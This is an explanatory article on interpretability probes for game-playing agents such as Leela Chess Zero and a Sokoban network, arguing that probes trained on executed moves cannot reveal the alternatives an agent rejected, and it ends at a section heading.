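# Probes trained on an agent's chosen moves and the rejected alternatives they miss

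## What is a probe, and what do its labels teach it?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers use to read information out of a neural network. They record the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, attach a label of their own to each recording, and train the probe to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the numbers contained information about the label. Researchers first used probes on image and language models, and more recently have used them on game-playing agents to find out whether those agents plan. For example, a probe can test whether the numbers inside a chess network already contain the move it will make two turns later.

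When an agent plans, it usually considers options it doesn't take. It may work out a route, find it blocked and take another. Much of what we want to know about its planning, such as how many options it weighs and how close it came to a different choice, concerns the routes it rejected. Whether a probe can detect them depends on its labels, and the usual labels record only what the agent went on to do.

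### Training a probe

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using learned weights and passes on the result. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input. A policy network takes in a situation, such as a chess position, and outputs a probability for each available action. The probabilities don't show how the network computed them, so researchers examine the activations.

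Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: each one takes a reading and leaves the network as it was. The procedure starts from a finished network. The experimenter runs it on many inputs, saves the activations h from one layer, and pairs each h with a label y. A linear probe then computes a score for every possible label k,

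score_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights, one per activation, and b_k is a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(score_k) / Σ_j exp(score_j), and training adjusts w and b to make the average of −log p_y (the cross-entropy loss) as small as possible. With only two labels this reduces to logistic regression: one score s, and a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Since a probe with enough weights could simply memorise its examples, the accuracy that counts is the accuracy on a held-out test set.

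Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If two linear probes on the same activations differ, the cause is almost always the labels. Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to the classes the image network was already learning to recognise, but they said any other set of labels would do. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) formally describes a probe's performance as depending on the original network, the data that trained it, the form of the probe, and the labelled dataset built for probing. Only the labelled dataset comes entirely from the experimenter's decision about what to ask.

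A toy case shows how much the labels matter. An agent stands at a fork, and one layer of its network has just two activations. The first is +1 when the agent is about to go left and −1 when it is about to go right. The second is +1 when the route it is about to reject would also have reached the goal, and −1 when that route is a dead end. Two experimenters record the same four situations but label them differently.

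| Activations | Label A: did the agent go left? | Label B: was the other route open? | Score from probe A | Score from probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | yes | yes | +3 | +3 |
| (+1, −1) | yes | no | +3 | −3 |
| (−1, +1) | no | yes | −3 | +3 |
| (−1, −1) | no | no | −3 | −3 |

Logistic regression gives weights of (3, 0) when trained on label A and (0, 3) when trained on label B. The size of the 3 depends on when training stops, but the direction of the weights doesn't. Both probes are right every time, with about 95% confidence. But probe A gives the top two rows the same score, although their activations differ. Its training worked correctly, because label A is "yes" for both rows and any weight on the second activation would have raised the loss. Someone with only probe A would have no reason to suspect that the second activation meant anything.

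### The two networks

Most of the evidence on planning and probes comes from two agents, one that plays chess and one that pushes boxes.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores continuations move by move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network with the search switched off, so that one pass through the network produces the move. A bot running on a similar policy network alone still holds ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well beyond most amateurs. The policy network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a separate set of activations for each token (roughly, each word), and its attention heads move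 information between tokens. Leela uses the 64 squares of the board instead of words, so an experimenter can test what the activations on g6 or h4 encode. The final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the square-by-square design added over 100 rating points to the full engine and brought it tournament wins over Stockfish, the perennial champion. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the policy network learned to match the share of visits that a search gave to each move, not just to name the winner, so it had some training signal about the runners-up too.

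The other agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built the agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), and trained it on reward alone, with no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure. It solved 99% of the test levels in their standard set, and it solved more of the harder levels when given extra computing time before its first move. The network is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory from one step to the next. In the usual version, three layers run three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. The memory is laid out like the board. In the copy examined by Bush, Chung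 and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of an 8×8 grid. Because the memory carries over, the agent's plan can change from tick to tick and from step to step, whereas the Leela network can change its plan only within its 15 layers.

### Three sources of labels

The most direct source of labels is the record of what the agent did. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of a Sokoban board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never". They could assign these labels only after an episode ended, because the labels depend on the agent's later moves. They collected 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 more, on separate levels, for testing. Their smallest probes had 160 weights, one for each combination of 32 activations and five possible labels.

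A second kind of label, the counterfactual label, records what the agent would have done on a branch it did not take. To get one, the experimenter has to put the agent on that branch. This is easy in chess. The experimenter plays the move the network rejected, adds a reply by the opponent, gives the network the resulting position and records the move it chooses. Sandmann and colleagues did something similar when selecting puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They played the correct first move for Leela and kept the puzzle only if Leela then gave more than 50% probability to each of its own remaining moves in the solution. They used Leela's outputs to filter positions, but the same outputs could serve as labels.

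Labels can also come from a solver outside the network, such as a conventional chess engine or a puzzle database. Jenner and colleagues took theirs from Lichess puzzles, which come with a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. They kept only puzzles where Leela itself prefers the listed moves, so the solver's line and the agent's line are the same in their data. The two sources give different labels when the agent errs. They may well also differ after a move the agent rejected, because a solver's label gives the best continuation and a counterfactual label gives the one this agent would play.

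These labels describe the agent's behaviour or the game, not what the network computed about an option while it was deciding. Inferring anything about deliberation from them takes further steps, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

### Present, decodable, used, considered

Information is present in a set of activations if some calculation, however complex, could recover it from them or at least narrow it down. Saying that information is present is therefore a very weak claim. A chess position determines its best continuation, so that continuation is present in the board before the network computes anything. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The page contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could decode it fast enough to escape the lion.

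Calling information decodable is a stronger claim than calling it present, because it means a simple probe can recover the information on inputs outside its training set. Within a single pass, later layers cannot hold more information about the input than earlier ones, but probes often do better on them because the layers rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low accuracy can mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to extract it. High accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, since Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a digit-recognition network already cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

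Neither claim establishes whether the network uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information did. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three variables from a transformer trained on nested brackets: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the bracket currently waiting to be closed. Erasing the activations that carried depth and distance barely affected performance, but cutting the attention link to the waiting bracket severely damaged it. The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layers where the information affects behaviour. In the language model examined in *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations began to affect behaviour only near layer 36. This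 result comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact layers should be treated with caution.

Inspecting a probe's weights also does not reliably show which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model, but the features most aligned with the probe's direction were poor guides to what drove the model's answers. Selecting features by activity as well as alignment flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

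The claim that matters most for rejected alternatives is that the network considered an option, meaning it represented and evaluated the option before its output was settled. Such an option is a candidate, and a rejected alternative is a candidate the agent does not choose. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared both paths, produced a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed some local rule, and the left turn looks the same in each case. Sion distinguishes between having information about a possible future, the processing that builds or updates that information, and that information's influence on the choice, and argues that each needs its own evidence.

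An agent can also use a fact about an option without considering a plan that involves it. For example, a Sokoban network might turn right because a wall blocks the corridor on the left, without necessarily having worked out any plan that ran through the corridor. A probe that decodes "corridor blocked" would be accurate, and intervening on that information would change the network's behaviour, even if the network had never considered and rejected such a plan.

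### Activation patching and log-odds reduction

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to interfere with the network's computation. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one that differs slightly, such as by a missing pawn. The experimenter then reruns the clean input, but replaces the activations at one chosen place (a single square in a single layer, for instance) with those from the corrupted run and lets the computation finish. If the output changes, the activations at that place carried information about the difference between the inputs, and the network was relying on it. If the output doesn't change, the conclusion is weaker, because patching can miss effects that are spread over several components (Cruz, 2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*).

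The usual measure of the shift is log-odds reduction, which is the move's log-odds before patching minus its log-odds after. A move with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1−p)), using natural logarithms. Jenner and colleagues measured an average reduction of 1.88 for one important square. A reduction of that size takes a move from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%, so the loss of probability depends on where the move started. A negative value means the patch made the move more likely. For example, a reduction of −1.88 takes a move from 50% to 87%.

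## Why does a probe trained on executed moves miss the options an agent rejected?

Chosen-move labels separate the move an agent played from every other legal move. Those other moves include both moves the agent evaluated and rejected and moves it never considered, and training pushes the probe to produce the same output for all of them. How much this hides the rejected moves depends on which layer the probe reads and how the agent picks among its candidates.

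### What the labels leave out

Suppose an agent evaluates a set C of candidates and plays one of them, m*. The experimenter then gives each legal move m a label: 1 if m = m*, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows m* can write down every label without knowing anything else about C. In the notation of information theory,

I(labels; C | m*) = 0

which means that for someone who already has the chosen move, the labels add no information about the candidates. Two agents that play the same moves in the same positions produce identical labels, even if one of them weighs ten options each time and the other only one. Recording more games won't help, and neither will a larger probe. The labels do identify one candidate per position, the chosen move itself, as long as the agent never plays a move it hasn't evaluated. They leave out the rest.

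A probe also trains on activations, which may be very different in the two agents, but it learns to use a feature only if that feature helps predict the label, as in the earlier example of the fork. If a layer already contains the chosen move in a form the probe can read, the probe can get every label right from that alone, so information about the other candidates can't improve its predictions.

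### A position with thirty legal moves

Suppose an agent considers three of the 30 legal moves in a chess position and plays one of them. Suppose also that one layer holds two numbers for each legal move: c is 1 if the agent considered the move and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 if the agent chose it and 0 otherwise.

| Kind of move | c | w | Number of moves | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never considered | 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
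| Considered and rejected | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chosen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe has to draw a straight line with the chosen move on one side and the other 29 on the other. Many lines would do. The maximum-margin separator is the line that keeps the nearest points on either side as far away as possible. Here the closest negative to the chosen move at (1, 1) is a rejected move at (1, 0), a distance of 1. No line between them can be more than 0.5 from both, and only a line that crosses the gap at right angles manages 0.5. That line is w = 0.5. The 27 points at (0, 0) also lie 0.5 away from it, so they don't move it. As a score, the separator is

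score = 0 · c + 2w − 1

which gives +1 to the chosen move and −1 to each of the others. A rejected move scores exactly like a move the agent never considered, although c sits in the same layer and would tell them apart perfectly.

At the fork, the activation that the probe ignored was unrelated to the label. Here c is related to the label, since every chosen move has c = 1. The separator still gives c no weight, because w predicts the label better and c adds no information beyond w.

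### Why the second-ranked guess is weak evidence

Most researchers train their probes by logistic regression and don't compute the maximum-margin separator directly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a line can separate the data perfectly, plain gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges very slowly, with the remaining difference shrinking only like 1/log t after t steps.

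In the 30-move example, the weight on w keeps growing, while the weight on c settles at ln 27, or about 3.3. As a share of the total, c's weight goes to zero, as their theorem requires, but a weight of 3.3 still ranks the rejected moves above the unconsidered ones. Once the probe's probability for a rejected move has fallen to 0.1%, its probability for an unconsidered move is about 0.004%. Both are so low that a researcher who looks only at the probe's answers will see no difference, but one who ranks the 29 unchosen moves by score will find the two rejected ones at the top.

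Adding a penalty on large weights, as is common, preserves even more of c. If the penalty is heavy enough to keep the weights very close to zero, c gets about 93% as much weight as w, because the weights then reflect how strongly each feature correlates with being the chosen move, and c correlates quite well.

The probe's second-ranked guess may not be the runner-up in the agent's deliberation, because the order of the losing moves depends on things unrelated to deliberation. For plain gradient descent, the limiting weight on c is ln(2 × unconsidered moves ÷ rejected moves). If the agent had considered 25 of the 30 moves and rejected 24, this would be ln(10/24), or about −0.9, and the probe would rank rejected moves below those the agent had not considered. As Soudry and colleagues point out, adaptive optimisers such as Adam change which separator training favours, so the order may also depend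 on the optimiser.

A more basic problem is that an agent that never compares moves could produce the same probe. Suppose a second agent's early layers mark the three captures on the board, and a stored rule then picks one of them. Let c now stand for "is a capture". The training data are the same 30 points with the same labels, so training produces the same probe, and its second and third guesses are the other two captures. Those guesses are rejected alternatives for the first agent, but only moves of a conspicuous type for the second. The usual test would not reveal the problem, because accuracy depends only on whether the chosen move comes first, not on the order of the other 29.

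The same caution applies to scores that count several guesses. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probes language models for the tokens they will write up to eight places ahead. Because a language model samples its output, the paper counts a prediction as correct if the true token is among the probe's top five. This is a reasonable way to measure how well the probe predicts the text the model went on to write, but it gives no reason to think the model considered the other four tokens as continuations.

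### Before the choice is settled

If w is absent, as in a layer where the agent has picked out its candidates but not yet compared them, the probe has only c to work with. The agent chooses one in three of the moves with c = 1 and none of the moves with c = 0, so the prediction with the lowest loss is 1/3 for each candidate and 0 for every other move. The probe now separates all three candidates from the other 27 moves, even though it is trained on the same labels as when w was available and it missed the rejected candidates.

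This probe looks worse by the usual measures. It identifies the chosen move correctly a third of the time, whereas the probe with access to w always does. When it classifies each move separately as chosen or not chosen, with a cut-off at 50%, it labels all 30 as not chosen and gets 29 right. Researchers usually pick the layer with the highest accuracy, which is the layer where the alternatives are hardest to detect.

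Real layers probably fall between the two cases. Suppose a layer marks one of the three candidates as the current front-runner, and the agent finally chooses it with probability q. The best predictions are then q for the front-runner and (1 − q)/2 for each of the other two.

| State of the choice | Front-runner | Each other candidate | Each unconsidered move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (q = 1/3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
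| Leaning (q = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nearly settled (q = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Settled (q = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe gives the other candidates less probability as the agent settles on a move, and in practice they would become hard to detect sooner. Activations rarely encode anything as cleanly as c, so the probe will also give moves the agent never considered a few per cent each, and a candidate at 0.05 is easily lost among them.

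Leela's ranking of moves settles late. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's own output head to each layer, a technique called the logit lens, and compared the resulting rankings with the final one. The correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones) stays near zero through the middle layers and rises sharply only in the last few. A trained probe might well find the eventual choice in an earlier layer than the output head does, but the middle layers still look like the better place to search for alternatives.

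They don't look like three candidates narrowing to one, though. If they did, the probabilities would start out spread over several moves and become concentrated. Sandmann and colleagues measured this spread (the entropy) and found it roughly constant from layer to layer. The network reorders its preferences as it goes and doesn't gradually sharpen them. So a move that ranks high in a middle layer may have been a serious candidate, or it may only have suited a crude preference that later layers replaced. (A plan that the agent holds for a while and then drops is easier to see, since at that moment it is the plan the agent is about to carry out.)

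### A spread prediction has two explanations

A probe's probabilities describe how well a weighted sum of the network's activations can predict the executed move. If the probe gives three moves a probability of one third each, that doesn't show that the network is still considering all three, because a network that has already selected a move can produce the same probabilities.

Suppose an agent chooses between moves A and B, and stores its decision in two activations that are each +1 or −1. If the two have the same sign, it will play A, and if they differ, it will play B. The agent has already decided, but no weighted sum of the two numbers can recover the decision. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe assigns 50% to each move every time, just as it would for an agent that really was undecided. A more flexible probe could decode this case, but if such a probe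 still splits its probability between moves in another case, the agent might have stored its decision in an encoding that is even harder to decode.

Bush and colleagues met a version of this problem in Sokoban. Besides their square-by-square probes, they trained larger ones on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. They suggest this is because the agent's plan consists of paths marked on the board, and it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow. That's plausible, and the square-by-square results support it. Taken alone, though, the poor predictions would also fit an agent with a single path in a form that the probe can't turn into a sequence of steps, or an agent that hasn't planned ten steps ahead.

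A third possibility, for language models that reason in writing, is that a probe reading that favours option B may mean only that the model is about to write "B". *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained probes at the points just before a model mentions one of the answers. In two model families, the probes recovered the answer the model was about to mention far better than the one it would finally give. They could not read the final answer above chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but they scored 0.857 one token before. The paper also reports a counterexample, with a different model, task and type of probe, in which the final answer was the stronger signal, so this isn't a general rule.

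### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

In machine learning, positive and unlabelled data is data in which some positives are labelled and all other examples are unlabelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed. A patient whose record doesn't list diabetes may still have it. An unlabelled example can therefore be either a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled. The same is true of the moves an agent didn't play. If "positive" means "candidate", the chosen move is a labelled positive, the rejected alternatives are unlabelled positives, and the moves the agent never considered are true negatives.

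This comparison is useful because there are known conditions under which one can recover the positives. Let x be what the probe reads about a move. If the agent plays only candidates, then

P(chosen | x) = P(candidate | x) × P(chosen | candidate, x).

A probe trained on chosen-move labels estimates the left-hand side, and the researcher wants the first factor on the right. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled cases are a completely random selection from the positives. The last factor is then a constant, r, whatever x is. Dividing by it gives

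P(candidate | x) = P(chosen | x) / r

so the probe's output is just the wanted probability multiplied by a constant, and its ranking of the moves needs no correction at all. They also show how to estimate r: average the classifier's output over held-out labelled examples. In an artificial dataset where they had labelled 20% of the positives, this gave 0.193 from only 20 examples.

The 30-move position satisfies the condition when the layer lacks w. Given only the activations, each of the three candidates then has a 1/3 chance of being the chosen move, so r is 1/3. Dividing the probe's outputs by 1/3 correctly gives 1 for the three candidates and 0 for the other moves.

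When the layer contains w, the condition fails completely, because the chance that a candidate is the choice is 1 if w = 1 and 0 if w = 0. The method for estimating r doesn't reveal this failure. A perfect probe outputs 1 on every chosen move, so the estimate of r is 1, and the researcher concludes that the agent considers exactly one move per position.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) relaxes this condition by letting the chance of a label (the propensity score) vary from one positive to another, and corrects for the variation by weighting. A labelled example with a propensity of 1/4 counts as four positives, three of them unlabelled. The correction works only if every positive has a nonzero chance of being labelled. If an agent always plays its best move and the activations contain the outcome of that choice, its rejected candidates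 have a propensity of zero, and no weighting of the chosen moves can represent them.

Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, that the more clearly positive an example is, the more likely it is to have a label. This still preserves the ranking, and it suits advertising, where people tend to click on the adverts that interest them most. It suits deliberation less well. If a chess network examined a sacrifice in depth and found it unsound, the sacrifice would be as clear an example as any of a move the network considered, but it would have almost no chance of being played.

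Without some assumption of this kind, the problem has no solution. Bekker and colleagues note that if any example can have any propensity, nobody can tell an unlabelled positive from a true negative. Economists face a similar problem with consumers, since a shopper who buys brand A may have preferred it to brand B or may never have noticed brand B. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) studies choices whose options are "unobservable mental constructs", and shows that many combinations of preferences and options considered will usually fit the same purchases. The paper still draws conclusions from the data by assuming a particular form for people's preferences and a minimum number of options considered. In its car insurance records, more than three in four households chose deductibles that make sense only if they had not considered some of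 the available ones. For a network, the equivalent of the assumption about preferences would be a trustworthy model of how it values moves, which is a large part of what researchers are trying to find out.

### Agents that choose at random

In the worst case above, the agent always plays its top move. Many agents sample from their policy instead, and an agent that picks at random among its candidates comes closer to meeting Elkan and Noto's condition.

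Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023) show in *Consider or Choose?* that if people choose uniformly at random among the products they consider, the distribution of consideration sets can be recovered exactly from purchase probabilities, given data on every possible menu. This works because removing product A from the shelf raises sales of product B only if some customers considered both. They conclude that when even unlimited data can't determine a model of this general type, the cause is probably the rule for picking the best product rather than the consideration stage.

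Sampling moves from the agent's policy exposes only some of the rejected options, because agents rarely pick uniformly. Suppose the policy gives 48% to the best move and 43% to a second candidate that the agent judges nearly as good. A third candidate, which the agent examined and found to lose material, gets 0.3%, the same as each of the 27 moves the agent never considered. A probe trained on enough sampled games would learn these probabilities even from the last layer, where the deterministic agent's alternatives had vanished. It would reveal the second candidate but miss the third, because the third is as improbable as the moves the agent never considered.

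Even if an agent picks randomly among its candidate moves, training a probe on the executed moves causes problems when the number of candidates varies between positions. Each candidate has a 50% chance of being chosen in a position with two candidates, but only a 10% chance in a position with ten. If the activations also contain the number of candidates, the probe's outputs will differ by a factor of five between moves that the agent considered equally. Its outputs are then comparable only within a position.

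At the last layer, the probe would add little, because it would only reproduce the policy's output probabilities, which can be read directly. At earlier layers, it might show when those probabilities form. Both uses require recording the move the agent sampled. If the experimenter records the policy's top move instead, as is common in chess, the labels no longer reflect the probabilities of the other moves. Labels that grade each move by how often a search visited it could preserve some of this information without sampling.

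### How strong is "cannot reveal"?

When an agent's choice is deterministic, chosen-move labels contain no information about the other candidates beyond the fact that they weren't chosen. A probe trained on these labels gives rejected and unconsidered moves the same answer if the layer contains the choice in a form the probe can read and the researcher looks at the probe's answers rather than its ranking of the moves it rules out. If either condition fails, the rejected alternatives may show up in the probabilities or the ranking, but confirming that the agent considered them takes evidence other than the labels.

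This limitation matters most for negative findings. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes on the directions in which boxes would later move, and reports no evidence that the agent represents several plans at the same time. At a layer where the agent has settled on a route, such a probe would give the same output whether the agent had rejected a second route or never had one, so the finding can't distinguish between the two. The finding is stronger evidence where the choice is still open, because the probe would have had some chance of detecting a second plan. Sion makes the general point that a failure to detect something is a result about the particular probe and the cases it was tried on, and doesn't by itself establish that the thing is absent from the model.

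A probe's failure to find rejected options also doesn't show whether the activations contain them. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for unused options without chosen-move labels. They trained small language models to find a path through a graph that had two correct paths and one decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. They then compressed the model's activations from before its answer into a short code, and measured how much information the code shared with the decoy and with the correct path the model did not give. In models trained with ordinary next-token prediction, the code shared 7.60 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones, counting only the problems the model solved.

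So the activations carried more information about the unused solution than about the decoy, and a method that didn't depend on the model's choices could detect this. This doesn't prove that the model deliberated, since a model that encoded only the connections between nodes might favour a valid path over a decoy without considering it as an answer. The ratios are also averages over many problems, so they can't show which alternatives were present in any one problem.

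## Which findings about planning agents rest on labels of the chosen line?

The best-known evidence that Leela and the Sokoban agent look ahead comes from studies that labelled one line per position, either the line the agent went on to play or the one it prefers. The Sokoban labels come directly from the agent's behaviour. The chess labels come from a puzzle database, but they aren't independent of Leela because of how the researchers selected the puzzles.

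### Selecting the chess puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move for the player whose turn it is. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In their running example, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The probe has to predict h4, the square where the third move lands, from the activations Leela computes before the first move.

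Three conditions cut the 900,000 puzzles to 22,500. Two of them use a much weaker version of Leela, with only 390,000 parameters.

| Network | Moves | Probability required | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | Each of the player's moves | At most 10% | Remove puzzles that simple heuristics can solve |
| Leela | Each of the player's moves | At least 50% | Keep puzzles that Leela solves |
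| Weaker network | The opponent's first reply | At least 50% | Keep puzzles where the reply is obvious |

The condition on Leela ensures that the database's line matches Leela's own. Leela receives each position in the line as a separate input, and if it gives the listed move at least half of its probability, no other move can rank higher. The labels are therefore, in effect, labels of Leela's chosen moves, even though they come from a database.

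The researchers set this condition because there is little reason to expect Leela to represent the correct line when it fails a puzzle. It may be looking ahead along some other line, but that "would be difficult to demonstrate without knowing what that line is". In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues write instead that a failed puzzle has many incorrect lines and only one correct one, so it's unclear which to look for. The condition on the opponent's reply has a similar purpose. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that if the opponent had two good replies, the researchers would no longer know which follow-up to search for.

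Sandmann and colleagues later decoded the correct line in thousands of puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so the restriction to puzzles Leela solves was not strictly necessary. But training a probe requires a known answer for every example, and a puzzle with one clear solution provides it.

The selected positions probably contain plenty of moves worth considering and rejecting. The weaker network puts at least 90% of its probability on moves other than the winning one. It may spread that probability thinly, but in many puzzles it presumably favours a natural-looking move that a stronger player would consider and reject. Sacrifices are also common. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has given up a piece there. A player who sacrifices a piece usually has quieter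 moves available, but the labels don't record them.

### The bilinear probe

The probe scores pairs of squares in the same way as one of Leela's attention heads, the twelfth in layer 12. For every pair of squares, an attention head computes how much information to move from one to the other, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Jenner and colleagues chose this design because, in 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest entry was the one for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

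Let h_y be the 768 activations at square y after some layer. Let t1 be the square where the first move lands, which the researchers read from Leela's output, and t3 the square where the third move lands. The probe computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t1) + c

Pr(t3 = y | t1) = exp(score(y)) / Σ_z exp(score(z))

where the sum runs over all 64 squares. The matrices U and V each compress 768 activations into 32 numbers, the dot product measures how well the two compressed versions match, and c is a learned constant. The probe is bilinear because the score, apart from the constant, is linear in each of the two sets of activations. U and V have about 49,000 weights between them. The researchers trained one such probe for each layer, and a second probe of the same form to predict which square the piece would come from.

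Accuracy on the third move's target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. That is well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, presumably because even random layers preserve some information about the pieces' positions. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that the probe's own training doesn't account for all of its accuracy. In these puzzles, Leela's activations contain the target square of its own move after next, in a form that a simple probe can read.

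Suppose Leela had also examined a different first move in the knight puzzle, with a follow-up on e7. The label for that puzzle is h4, so e7 counts as just as wrong as a1 or any other square. The probe's 64 probabilities also have to sum to 1, so it can give e7 more probability only by giving other squares less. In the 8% of test puzzles where the probe picks the wrong square, it may sometimes have found the follow-up to a move Leela rejected, but we can't use the labels to tell those cases from ordinary mistakes.

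A researcher could replace t1 with the square where a rejected first move would land, and the probe would return a most likely follow-up. But it was trained only on first moves that Leela prefers, and the dataset has no labels for checking its answer on any other first move.

Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several. One would expect their 92% whether Leela works out only one line or works out follow-ups to five candidate moves, with the chosen line being the easiest to read by layer 12. Jenner told Filan about a similar ambiguity. The experiments don't show whether Leela starts from an attractive checkmate and looks for a move that prepares it, or considers several first moves and judges each by its follow-ups.

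### The causal tests use the same line

Jenner also told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about Leela's mechanism. The paper's other evidence comes from interventions, which don't use a trained probe. The interventions still depend on the listed line, because it determines which squares the researchers interfere with and which move's log-odds they measure.

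Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest reduction in each puzzle from patching any of 61 other squares, which excluded the first move's target and the square where the corrupted position differed. These maxima averaged 0.55. In another test, they set to zero the single attention entry that had inspired the probe. This reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. So in many of these positions, Leela relies on the information it contains about its future move.

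Comparing the third move's target square with the other 61 squares is a good way to show that the target is special, but it could easily miss a rejected alternative. If Leela compares two candidate moves, disrupting the squares that support the rejected move should make the chosen move more likely. The log-odds reduction would then be negative, and taking the largest value over the 61 squares would hide it.

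The choice of corrupted positions also makes alternatives harder to find. The researchers discarded any that greatly improved Leela's winning chances, because these often hurt the original move only by making another move extremely good. This made sense for isolating look-ahead along the listed line, but it removed many cases where a different move replaces the original.

Jenner told Filan that the team had also tried something closer to a test of alternatives, using a few puzzles with two different first moves that each start a similar checkmate. When they intervened on one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as if the network had represented either move as sufficient to win. They never published this, partly because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles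 automatically. Cruz later used patching to study positions with two competing lines more systematically.

### Later moves on the same line

Cruz also extended the probes to the fifth and seventh moves of the principal variation, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for the fifth move and collected 2,200 longer ones for the seventh. Accuracy fell for more distant moves. For the seventh move, the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect.

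In five-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, probes also found the opponent's moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. Patching those squares had little direct effect on Leela's choice. The opponent's second reply (the fourth move) was harder to decode than the player's fifth move, even though it comes earlier. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly than its own. Another possible reason is that Jenner and colleagues required only the opponent's first reply to be obvious, so the opponent may have had a real choice on the fourth move.

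All of these moves belong to one line, so the probes measure how far Leela looks along it, not how many lines it considers. If a network examined each first move to a depth of three, the probes would predict the third move well and the seventh badly, whether it examined ten first moves or only one.

The seventh-move result is ambiguous for another reason. In the longer puzzles, Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but set no such condition on later ones. Cruz also dropped the requirement that the opponent's reply be obvious to the weaker network. Leela's expected continuation may therefore differ from the listed one by the fifth or seventh move. Low accuracy could mean that Leela's look-ahead is running out, as Cruz believes, or that the probe is being tested on a move outside that continuation. Accuracy also falls by the fifth move in the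 reused puzzles, where the filter covered all of the player's moves, so the decline is probably real, but it is less certain where the look-ahead ends.

### Labels from finished Sokoban episodes

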